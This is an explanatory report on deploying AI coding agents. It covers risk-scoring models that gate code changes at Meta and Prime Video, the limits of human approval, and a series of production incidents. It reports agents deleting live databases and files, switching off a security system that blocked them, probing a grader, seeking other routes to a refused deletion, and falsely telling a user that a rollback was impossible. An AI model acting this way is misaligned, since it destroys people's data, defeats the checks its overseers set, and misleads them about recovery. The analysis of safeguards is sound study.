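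Other agents deleted live copies of data from a database cluster, or wiped a machine to make it rejoin the cluster after a network fault. In two of the combinations, the agent switched off a security system across a group of seven machines because a single rule was blocking it. In a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre, some agents repaired the broken trust between two systems but cut off a third system.

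Such commands were rare among those that Gao and colleagues flagged. They flagged 27 of the 16,511 recorded commands, and 22 of the 27 were the attempts to probe the grader. The logs were incomplete and an LLM judge did the screening, so the true number may be higher. Even a low count matters, because a single command can delete a database.

Agents can also do damage by leaving work unfinished. They passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked after the repair and 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last, but only 38.9% of checks on whether they had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from two tasks, and many of the failures were minor, such as leaving an incident marked as open.

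One success in three attempts is less reassuring when a failed attempt can do damage. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly and 10 of the 12 tasks (83.3%) at least once in three attempts. Gao and colleagues rebuilt the system before each attempt, whereas in production the second attempt starts with whatever the first left behind, and retrying cannot restore a deleted log.

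Agents have done worse than people at repairing databases. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a benchmark of faults in live PostgreSQL databases, where human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

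## Risk scores and the decision to release a change

Reliability figures for an agent describe its work in general, but a release decision concerns a single change. Some companies have a model score each diff for risk and hold back the diffs with the highest scores. The best-documented example is Meta's Diff Risk Score, which rates how likely a diff is to cause an outage.

### Code freezes

The score replaced the code freeze, a period in which a company stops releasing changes. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) trace the practice to when companies shipped software on tapes and discs and could hardly correct a mistake afterwards. Meta releases new code all the time, so its freezes were short. They covered weekends, when few engineers were around to repair an outage, and holidays and other events with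 heavy traffic.

Meta's first freezes blocked every diff, and engineers objected that many diffs, such as changes to internal tools, could not affect users. Meta then asked experts to list the parts of the codebase where changes seemed most dangerous. Mockus and colleagues applied these lists to past diffs and found that they would have blocked 27.3% of all diffs and 38% of those that had caused outages. Blocking the same share at random would have caught about 27% of the outage-causing diffs, so the experts did only somewhat better than chance. Blocking by folder also treats a corrected comment the same as a risky edit in the same file.

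A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a diff and converts the total into a probability, caught 60.8% while holding the same share. The strongest feature was whether an earlier change to the same files had caused an outage. Some other weights were awkward. For example, diffs with more reviewers were riskier, probably because engineers ask for more reviewers when a change worries them. Meta did not want to deploy a model that seemed to discourage review, and it could choose other features that predicted about as well.

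Over the winter holidays of 2023, the regression held back 16% of diffs, and engineers released about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more diffs were released and outages fell by 52%. Other things also changed between the two winters, so the gate may not account for all of the improvement. Meta (2025) also reports that during one major event in 2024 it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on the service.

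### From two tokens to one score

The regression uses facts about a diff, such as the number of files, but not the code itself. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested language models that read the diff's title, its test plan (the checks its author ran) and the changed code.

They decided against simply asking a model for a risk figure, because its figures for different diffs might not be comparable. Instead, they fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained existing models further, on past diffs. Each diff ended with a label: 1 if it had caused an outage and 0 if it had not. For a new diff, almost all of the next token's probability should fall on "0" and "1", and the system reads these two probabilities directly. A simple way to combine them is:

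risk score = P(1)/(P(0) + P(1))

If "0" has a probability of 0.72 and "1" has 0.24, the score is 0.24/0.96, or 0.25.

A risk score of 25% does not mean a 25% chance of an outage. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two diffs in a thousand cause an outage at Meta. A model trained on so few harmful examples could be right almost every time by always predicting no outage, so Abreu and colleagues resampled the training data until one diff in six was harmful. This raised the odds of harm from about 1:500 to 1:5, so a model that learned the new mix perfectly would overstate the odds by a factor of about 100. A score of 50%, or odds of 1:1, would then mean actual odds of about 1:100, or about a 1% chance of an outage.

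The inflated scores still rank diffs in the right order, and Meta's gates depend only on the order. Engineers run the model on several months of past diffs, find the score that the riskiest 10%, for example, exceeded, and hold new diffs that score higher. Meta set the threshold at the riskiest 5% for weekends, 10% for periods of medium impact, and 50% for times like Black Friday. An engineer whose diff is held can make it safer, wait for the period to end, or ask for an exception.

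### Results from 2024

Abreu and colleagues compared the models on 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023, 305 of which caused outages. The table shows the share of those 305 that each model caught.

| Model | Riskiest 5% held | Riskiest 10% held | Riskiest 50% held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, untuned | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
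| iDiffLlama-13B, untuned | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

For the untuned models, a small separate classifier predicted the risk from the language model's internal representation of the diff. Both untuned models did worse than the regression. The best fine-tuned model caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many harmful diffs as the regression at the three levels. At the 50% level, the difference was only 12 diffs (270 against 258). This model was the smaller of the two language models, and Abreu and colleagues attributed its better performance to its earlier training on Meta's past diffs as well as on code.

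The best model also worked in a part of Meta that it had not been trained on. It caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of the 160 harmful diffs there at the three levels, more than that organization's own regression model did at each level.

The test replayed past data, so "caught" means only that the gate would have held the diff. The diff's author might have found the fault during the delay, or released the same code on Monday and caused the same outage with more colleagues around to fix it. Meta was also using simpler risk models to hold some diffs in July 2023. Any outages those models prevented are missing from the data, which may make the regression look worse than it was.

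### Why most held diffs are harmless

Suppose developers submit 10,000 diffs, of which two per thousand, or 20, would cause an outage. A gate that holds the riskiest 10% and catches 40% of the harmful diffs gives these results:

| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Harmless | 992 | 8,988 | 9,980 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The gate catches four times as many harmful diffs as holding the same number at random, which would catch two in every 1,000 held. It lowers the chance that a released diff causes an outage from 0.20% to 0.13%, but most harmful diffs are still released. More than 99% of the held diffs are harmless, so an engineer whose diff is held has good reason to think it is fine.

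The risk is far from even within the held group. Applying the best model's 2024 results to the same 10,000 diffs gives the chance of an outage in each band of scores:

| Band | Diffs | Harmful diffs | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 500 | 5.2 | 1.05% |
| Next 5% | 500 | 3.2 | 0.64% |
| Next 40% | 4,000 | 9.2 | 0.23% |
| Safest 50% | 5,000 | 2.3 | 0.05% |

### When a delay is worth its cost

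Let *p* be the chance that a diff causes an outage, *L* the cost of the outage and *D* the cost of the delay. Releasing the diff costs *pL* on average. Holding it costs *D*, assuming that someone finds the fault in the meantime. The team should therefore hold the diff when:

*pL* > *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/*L*

Suppose a delay costs $500 in engineers' time and an outage costs $100,000. The threshold is then a 0.5% chance of an outage, so the team should hold the first two bands, or 10% of diffs. If an outage costs $300,000 during a holiday, the threshold falls to 0.17% and the team should also hold the third band, for a total of 50% of diffs. It therefore makes sense to change the threshold with the season while keeping the same model.

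Engineers don't always find the fault during a delay. If they find it only half the time, holding a diff saves *pL*/2 on average, and the threshold doubles. At the ordinary cost of $100,000, the team should then hold only the riskiest 5% of diffs, and holding those is barely worthwhile.

The rule requires real probabilities, which a score trained on resampled data does not provide. A diff from the safest half has about a 0.05% chance of causing an outage, but if the model overstates the odds by a factor of 100, the diff's score is about 4%. Every band would then exceed the 0.5% threshold, and the gate would hold nearly every change, effectively creating a code freeze. Dividing the odds by 100 before applying the rule corrects the scores.

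Overconfidence pushes high scores too high and low scores too low. If a diff has a 1% chance of causing an outage but gets a corrected score of 0.1%, the gate releases it, which saves $500 but adds an expected loss of $1,000. If another diff has a 0.2% chance but a score of 2%, the team spends $500 to avoid an expected loss of $200. The team can recalibrate the score on past outcomes, but 10,000 diffs provide only about 20 outages to learn from.

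A gate that always holds the riskiest 10% of diffs avoids these errors of scale, but it holds the same share even when the overall risk changes. If every diff became twice as likely to cause an outage, the gate would still hold 1,000 diffs, and the number of harmful diffs released would rise from 12 to 24.

Another way to improve the tradeoff is to make the intervention less burdensome. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, ran a randomized trial on more than 15,000 diffs from Meta's riskiest 5%. In the treatment group, the system added a recommended reviewer and showed a warning that diff authors could dismiss by giving a reason. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

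However, a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer outages. The test plan is one of the model's inputs, so a longer plan may lower the score of a diff whose code hasn't changed. Using the model's score is still probably better than asking people to rate their own changes. *SENTRY* (2026), which describes a scoring system for a financial institution, criticizes the old questionnaire for rewarding people who knew how to make a change look safe.

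### Showing where the risk is

Engineers want to know why a gate has held their diff, especially when most held diffs are harmless. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published a way to highlight the code behind a high risk score. Their method uses attention weights, which measure how much a language model draws on each input token as it produces the next one. They took the weights at the step where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced its "0" or "1" and combined them into a score for each block of changed code.

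To test the highlights, engineers marked the lines that had caused real outages. The two highest-scoring blocks included at least one of these lines in 53.85% of the diffs and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average, or about 35 lines. Highlighting the 30 highest-scoring lines individually did equally well and left slightly less to read, but scattered lines are hard to understand without the code around them.

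The test set was probably small, since nearly all the coverage figures are multiples of 1/26, which suggests 26 diffs or a multiple of 26. Liu and colleagues compare the highlights only with no highlights, so they don't show whether a simpler rule, such as highlighting the two largest blocks, would do as well.

They avoided written explanations because a language model might hallucinate one. An invented reason could send an engineer to the wrong part of the diff, whereas a highlight always marks code that exists. A highlight can still mislead, because attention doesn't show whether a block raised or lowered the risk score. Of 55 early responses from developers, 48 were negative. In written comments, developers complained about this ambiguity and about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. Unhappy users may be more likely to respond, but the faults they described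 are real. A year earlier, Meta had named plain-language explanations as one of its aims for the score.

### Prime Video's system

Amazon's Prime Video also froze releases during live events, such as Thursday night American football. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) built a model to flag only the risky changes for human review. Unlike Meta's regression, it uses no information about the author or the history of the files, so it works on new projects and raises fewer privacy concerns.

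The system describes each change with 28 features in three groups:

- **Structure:** measures of the code, including the length of files, the number of functions and how deeply the code nests its conditions.
- **Size of the change:** the number of lines and files changed.
- **Quality:** the type of change, such as a bug fix, and violations of coding style.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracts most of the features, which saves writing a separate tool for each programming language. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, then predicts the risk.

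Kurup and colleagues tested several classifiers on public data from Apache projects and on 2,980 changes at Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents. Precision is the share of flagged changes that were risky, and recall is the share of risky changes that the model flagged.

| Classifier | Prime Video precision | Prime Video recall | Apache precision | Apache recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.6% | 78.8% | 68.9% | 87.5% |
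| Random forest | 81.1% | 83.0% | 60.3% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with examples | 15.7% | 77.9% | 12.7% | 87.2% |
| Logistic regression | 11.6% | 19.9% | 12.4% | 21.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, found nearly as many risky changes as XGBoost when asked directly, but it flagged about five harmless changes for each risky one. It had the same 28 features in its prompt but, unlike XGBoost, had not been trained on past incidents.

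Kurup and colleagues ran an ablation on Prime Video's XGBoost model, removing groups of features to see what each contributed. The full model had an F1 score of 0.846. The score fell to 0.781 without the structural features but was 0.848 without the size features. With the size features alone, it was only 0.565. The researchers conclude that complexity predicts risk better than the volume of change does. The number of changed lines was among the stronger features in Meta's regression, but the two findings may not conflict, because Prime Video's structural features include file length.

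The Prime Video results seem better than the model would achieve in live use. Prime Video's XGBoost model flagged about 4% of changes and caught 79% of the risky ones, while Meta's best model caught 26% by holding 5%. The 149 risky changes came from only 100 code reviews, and the test split changes at random instead of by date. Closely related changes could therefore be in both the training data and the test data, which would make the risky ones easier to recognize. Prime Video had not yet run the model alongside real releases.

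Risky changes also made up 5% of this data, compared with 0.2% of Meta's. At Meta's base rate, XGBoost's precision would fall from 93% to about 32% if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

### When agents write most of the code

Meta's published model was trained on diffs submitted before mid-2023, when people wrote nearly all the code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffs per developer later rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. A risk model trained on people's diffs could be less accurate on agents' diffs, which may look different or fail for different reasons.

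Coding agents' commits (saved changes) look different from people's. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, studied 7.8 million commits in 1,226 public projects. Claude Code's typical commit message had 73 words and its median commit changed 60 lines, compared with 10 words and 21 lines for people. A model that associates large changes with risk may therefore score agents' changes too high. Features such as the author's experience also lose their meaning when the author is an agent.

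Suppose agents write half of the 10,000 diffs and people write the other half, with 10 harmful diffs in each half. If the scores were fair, holding the riskiest 5%, or 500 diffs, would catch 5.2 harmful ones. If the agents' scores were so inflated that all 500 held diffs were theirs, the gate would hold the riskiest 10% of agents' diffs, catch 4.2 of their 10 harmful ones, and release everything people wrote. The total caught would fall by only one, so the company might not notice that the gate no longer covers human work.

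Such differences in appearance would affect a model less if its output depended on what the change does. *Probing Pre-trained Language Models on Code Changes* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that edits that altered the meaning of a change had little effect on the models tested, which suggests that they relied on superficial cues. The models tested were smaller than Meta's, which may do better.

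Evidence on how often agents' code fails is mixed:

- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often than people's.
- *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites a count by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, of 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code.

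These studies measure different things, and a reviewer can find many issues in code that nobody ever reverts. Agents may also get easier tasks. None of the three studies counts outages, so none gives the base rate that a gate like Meta's needs.

Agents leave faults that tests of the requested feature miss, so an agent's diff can pass its tests and still need a gate. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 past changes that had each introduced a defect developers later repaired, and gave eleven models the original tasks. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without leaving the same defect. When told about the defect, they succeeded 91.2% of the time. These results don't show that agents are worse than people, because the benchmark includes only changes where a human author and reviewer had also missed the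 defect.

Meta has the most experience with scoring AI-written diffs. Its RADAR system uses the Diff Risk Score to choose diffs that can be released without human review. By default, a person's diff must be among the safest 5%, while an agent's must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from a source with a good record. Diffs must also satisfy fixed rules and pass a language model's review. Adams and colleagues report that the diffs RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other diffs.

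Much of that gap must come from the selection of safer diffs. In the 2024 test, the safer half of diffs caused outages at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half, and RADAR's other filters also select for safety. The low incident rate is encouraging, since a score that had stopped working could have let many harmful diffs through. But many of the agents' diffs do simple jobs, such as removing unused code, and would have been safe whatever their scores.

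Kurup and colleagues argue that their features still apply to AI-written code because structure and style describe the change regardless of who wrote it, but they did not test this. A direct test, which none of these studies reports, would hold back the same share of human-written and AI-written diffs and compare how many harmful ones the gate catches in each group.

A company could run that test on its own data if it records which diffs agents wrote. Identifying them afterwards is unreliable. The best detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested on their full data had an AUC of 0.859, but only 33% of the commits it flagged came from agents, because agents wrote 6% of the total. The company would also have to wait for faults to appear. In the benchmark by Patel and colleagues, the median time between a change and the repair of its defect was 88 days, by which time the company may have switched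 to a newer agent.

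## Human approval, permissions and failures in production

A risk gate can hold back a diff, but an agent with access to a live system can delete a database without submitting one. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's actions first. In principle, a team could then use even an unreliable agent safely, because that person would refuse every harmful action.

### The argument for approval

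The argument rests on four premises:

1. Every action that could do serious harm reaches a person before it takes effect.
2. That person sees enough true information to recognize the harm.
3. The person still pays attention after many approvals.
4. The refusal comes in time to prevent the damage.

The share of harmful actions that approval stops is the product of four success rates, each measured on the actions that met the earlier conditions. Suppose 90% of harmful actions reach a person, the information is good enough for 80% of those, the person pays attention to 80% of that subset, and 95% of the refusals come in time. Approval then stops only about 55% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95), even though each condition is met at least 80% of the time.

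### Actions that nobody approved

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent found that two sets of credentials did not match and deleted a database volume to fix the problem. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that the agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, but the rule evidently did not block the command.

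Mallett describes Cursor as an Anthropic product, but only the model was Anthropic's. Mallett also quotes Crane as writing that three months of reservations were gone, but reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Crane presumably wrote before the recovery.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) relays a developer's Reddit account of losing a personal website's live database in July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and let it run commands. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, the tool Prisma uses a temporary "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database's address. Prisma cleared all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated files.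 Two tables disappeared because the files had never included them. Backups saved only part of the data, but the developer could recover most of the rest from other sources.

In September, an agent deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes while rebuilding a test environment for software that analyses stock-options data. The test environment contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which cites a TechRadar report, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It also irreparably damaged the project's Git repository, the record of every earlier version. Other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

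None of these accounts mentions anyone approving the deletion. The first premise had therefore failed before anyone's judgment or attention could matter.

An agent's permissions can also let it bypass a company's approval rule. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, went down in one region. Anonymous Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, caused the 13-hour outage when it chose on its own to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

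Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says that no customers contacted it about the interruption and that it has since required peer review for production access. In its statement, Amazon does not say whether Kiro chose the deletion. Both accounts could be true, since the role determined what Kiro could delete and Kiro could still have chosen badly within those limits.

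### What the approver can see

Even if the developer in the July case had required approval for every command, the deletion might still have happened. `prisma migrate diff` looks like a harmless comparison, and a reviewer who saw only the command could easily have approved it. To recognize the danger, the reviewer would have had to check one parameter, the database address, and know what Prisma does with a shadow database. A warning that the command would empty 22 live tables would have been hard to miss.

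AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that showing a reviewer only the proposed action turns review into a formality. It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences, with the deciding facts highlighted. However, a summary written by the agent may contain the same mistake as the action. For example, if the agent misidentifies a production database as disposable, its summary will describe the proposed command as safe. The list of consequences should therefore come from a dry run or another automated check where possible.

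After a failure, a false statement from an agent can also lead a user to give up on recoverable data. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted data from a live application belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

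*AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) reports that Replit acknowledged it had not sufficiently separated development and production data. Replit has since separated the two by default and keeps the agent away from production data during development. This protects users whether or not the agent's statements are true.

Within minutes of its mistake, the agent in the July 2026 case stopped work, told the developer that it had destroyed the database and accepted the blame. Such a report helps the developer start recovery sooner. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain its mistake, it listed the rules it had broken. That account is weaker evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards that does not describe the process that led to the command.

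### Attention over many approvals

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, doubts that people can keep reviewing agents' actions carefully. In remarks to The Register, reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Brandwine predicted that people asked for repeated approvals would do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one. Brandwine compared them to emergency room nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but respond less after weeks of false alarms.

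A simple calculation supports this worry. If a reviewer sees 200 actions a day and one in a thousand is harmful, a harmful action will arrive about once a working week. Reading every action for two minutes would take nearly seven hours a day. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time but would catch none of the harmful actions.

AWS also warns in its guidance that sending every action to a person for approval leads reviewers to approve requests without checking them. It recommends letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter rules to operations such as deleting data or moving money. It also advises teams to look for signs of fatigue in their approval records and adjust these requirements accordingly. A team could test for fatigue directly by inserting harmless requests that a careful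 reviewer should refuse and counting how many of them are approved.

Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells AI agents and benefits if customers use them with fewer human checks. Amazon's interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, and Brandwine offers an analogy and personal experience instead of measurements. But that interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and AWS still recommends human approval for the riskiest actions.

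Amazon's proposed alternative, which Brandwine calls end-to-end accountability, makes the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs record that it acted on a particular person's behalf. Accountability may encourage people to deploy agents more carefully, but it does not by itself prevent a deletion.

Reviewers can also give a model's comments too much weight. *AI in the Pipeline* (Rao, 2025) describes adding a language model to a company's build and release process. The model commented on pull requests, and reviewers felt obliged to fix everything it mentioned, though some of its comments were wrong. It flagged an import of the Python library pandas as unused in code that plainly used it, so deleting the line would have broken the program. It also recommended a JavaScript testing tool for a project with no JavaScript.

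Rao responded by labelling comments "advisory" unless another program could confirm them, as a code checker can confirm whether an import is unused. Rao also moved the model out of the process that every change had to go through, which the model had lengthened from about eight minutes to between 18 and 22.

Rao's account is one engineer's experience without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how often reviewers accept bad advice. To measure that, researchers could give reviewers diffs with known faults, add a model's comment that the diff looks safe to a random subset, and compare how many faults they find with and without the comment. Meta's randomized trial of warnings on risky diffs measured changes in the risk score, so it doesn't answer this question either.

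### Refusals that come too late or do not hold

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and the September agent deleted its files in under two minutes. A person watching the agent's output would have had little chance to intervene in the first case and not much more in the second. The agent therefore has to wait for approval before it runs the command.

AWS recommends a time limit for each approval request, a second reviewer to contact and a safe default if nobody answers, typically blocking the action. During an outage, however, blocking can do more harm than acting. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute and a rollback would end it, waiting 20 minutes for the on-call engineer to wake up and respond costs $20,000. A team may reasonably approve some easily reversed mitigations in advance, such as a rollback to yesterday's version.

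AWS calls this kind of standing approval a persistent trust grant and advises limiting it to a specific command, form of parameters or resource. In the July case, a grant restricted to the address of a test database would have blocked the deletion, which a grant for every use of `prisma migrate diff` would have allowed.

A refusal also fails if the agent gets the same result another way. Brandwine describes agents that are asked to upgrade a database and fixate on deleting and recreating it. If the agent learns only that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to delete it. According to Brandwine, agents do much better when the refusal explains that the action would harm production and the prompt tells them to avoid such harm. Brandwine gives no figures, and the PocketOS case shows that an agent can break a written rule. Explanations may reduce the number of attempts,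 but permissions still have to block the rest.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents within a week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, reports that the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI coding assistant Q was partly responsible. On March 5, a six-hour failure locked shoppers out of checkout, prices and their account details. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in that incident, which was caused, according to the documents, by a production change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process.

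Amazon disputes that AI-written code caused the outages, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If this was the March 2 incident, AI tools played no part in the much larger incident.

The wiki incident is still a direct counterexample to the approval argument, because the model's output went through a person before it affected the live system, and that person acted on it anyway. The error was an outdated fact from a real document, so checking that the document existed would not have caught it. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, and blames an engineer's mistake and systems that let it spread further than they should have. Those problems were probably easier to fix than the model's bad advice, but the advice also contributed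 to the incident.

Other details remain in dispute. Roytburg reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. According to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions, the reference was deleted before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document. The deletion could have been an attempt to hide an embarrassing finding or the correction of a mistaken draft. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* criticizes Amazon for publishing two rebuttals of the newspaper in three weeks, on February 20 and March 11, but it does not settle what happened either.

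The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Business Insider reported a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. During the reset, engineers had to get two people to review each change, document it in an internal tool and pass automated checks against central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". These rules applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, so Amazon's denial does not contradict Business Insider's report.

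A second reviewer adds less protection than expected when some faults are not visible in the diff. Suppose each reviewer finds 80% of the visible faults and they work independently. If all faults are visible, two reviewers find 96%. If only half are visible, one reviewer finds 40% of all faults and two find 48%. For example, the diff would not reveal a fault that comes from an outdated wiki page both reviewers believe. Hall objects that more approvers lengthen the queue without making anyone better informed, and prefers small diffs with a description of what behaviour has changed, what happens when a dependency fails, and how the team will detect and undo a mistake.

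Terkowitz (2026) published later guidance from Amazon to its engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The October 2026 memo urges engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible but to judge work by its long-term outcomes. It calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" because people may pursue them at the expense of what matters, but adds that they have correlated well with useful results so far. Rewarding engineers for the number of changes they make would affect approval by giving reviewers more to read and less time for each change.

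### Model errors and access errors

The table separates the error in each model's output from the conditions that let it do damage.

| Incident | Error in the output | What let it do damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted live data; false statement about rollback | Development and production data not properly separated |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 (*Financial Times* account) | Chose to delete and recreate an environment | Misconfigured role |
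| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Advice from an outdated wiki | Engineer followed it; systems let the mistake spread |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a database to fix a credential problem | Agent could delete without approval |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Named the live database as a temporary one | Direct write access to the live database; incomplete backups |
| Stock-options project, September 2026 | Treated pointers as ordinary folders | Live files within reach; no remote backup |

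Only the Replit case includes a clear hallucination, the claim that the rollback was impossible. The July agent used a real command and a real address, so its error was simply choosing the wrong database.

Single incidents cannot establish the other three faults, but these incidents suggest where to look. Kiro (in the *Financial Times* account), the PocketOS agent and the agents that Brandwine describes all tried to solve a problem by deleting something. That could be a bias towards starting afresh, perhaps because deleting and rebuilding is often harmless in a test environment. But these cases became public because they were destructive, so they are weak evidence of how often agents choose deletion. The September agent may have been brittle on Windows junctions, but testing this would require comparing its error rate on folders with and without them. None of the accounts reports how confident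 the agent said it was, so overconfidence is impossible to judge.

Poor access controls and backups seem to have been the main failures in most of these incidents. A more accurate agent would have made fewer such mistakes, but the same mistakes would have done little harm if the agent had worked on separate test data or lacked permission to delete. In the September case, even just a complete copy of the files on another machine would have prevented permanent loss, leaving only a delay while they were restored.

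### Counting outages linked to AI

Individual incidents cannot show how common such failures are. The debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organization had experienced an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. Some 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause.

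Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if companies think AI-written code needs more debugging. The respondents worked on complex, mission-critical software, where incidents are costly and people are likely to remember them. They decided for themselves whether an incident was linked to AI and, in the second question, what counted as a hallucination.

Even if every answer is accurate, the 81% figure doesn't show that AI-assisted changes are riskier than others. At Meta, about two diffs in a thousand cause an outage. If a company released 830 AI-assisted changes in six months and each carried that ordinary risk, its chance of at least one outage would be 1 − 0.998⁸³⁰, or about 81%. Large companies often release far more changes than that. A useful survey would count outages per thousand changes separately for AI-assisted and other code, and adjust for the difficulty of the work.

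The leaders in Undo's survey also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. If that is even roughly right, reviewers are approving many changes without the understanding that approval is meant to ensure. However, the figure is based on managers' estimates, and the survey gives no comparable figure for code written by people.

People can also blame AI for outages it did not cause. In October 2025, a failure in DynamoDB, a database service, spread widely through AWS. Hall notes that AWS traced it to a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which of several processes finishes first. The fault was in the automation that manages DNS, which translates names into network addresses, and it erased DynamoDB's address for a whole region. The published cause did not involve AI-written code, but the automation, like an AI agent, could change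 a live system faster than a person could intervene.

### Read-only access, undo and fixed rules

Some safeguards do not depend on a reviewer noticing a bad action. The simplest is to give an agent read-only access unless its task requires more. The account itself has to block writes to the live database, because a command's name does not reliably show what the command does. For example, `prisma migrate diff` sounds read-only but has emptied a database, an accident that such an account prevents. Some diagnosis also has to be done on a copy, because opening a damaged database can overwrite its log, as in InfraBench.

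Being able to undo an agent's actions limits the damage from those its permissions allow. This requires backups that the agent cannot change, stored on a separate system, and a team that has practised restoring them. The September agent damaged both the files and their history, so the history could not serve as a backup. A team that has restored its data before will not have to rely on an agent's statement about whether a rollback is possible. Anything written after the last backup may still be lost.

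Staged release suits code and configuration but offers little protection against a command that deletes a shared database, because the deletion can affect everyone at once. A team can sometimes stage a deletion by hiding the data first and deleting it a week later if nothing breaks.

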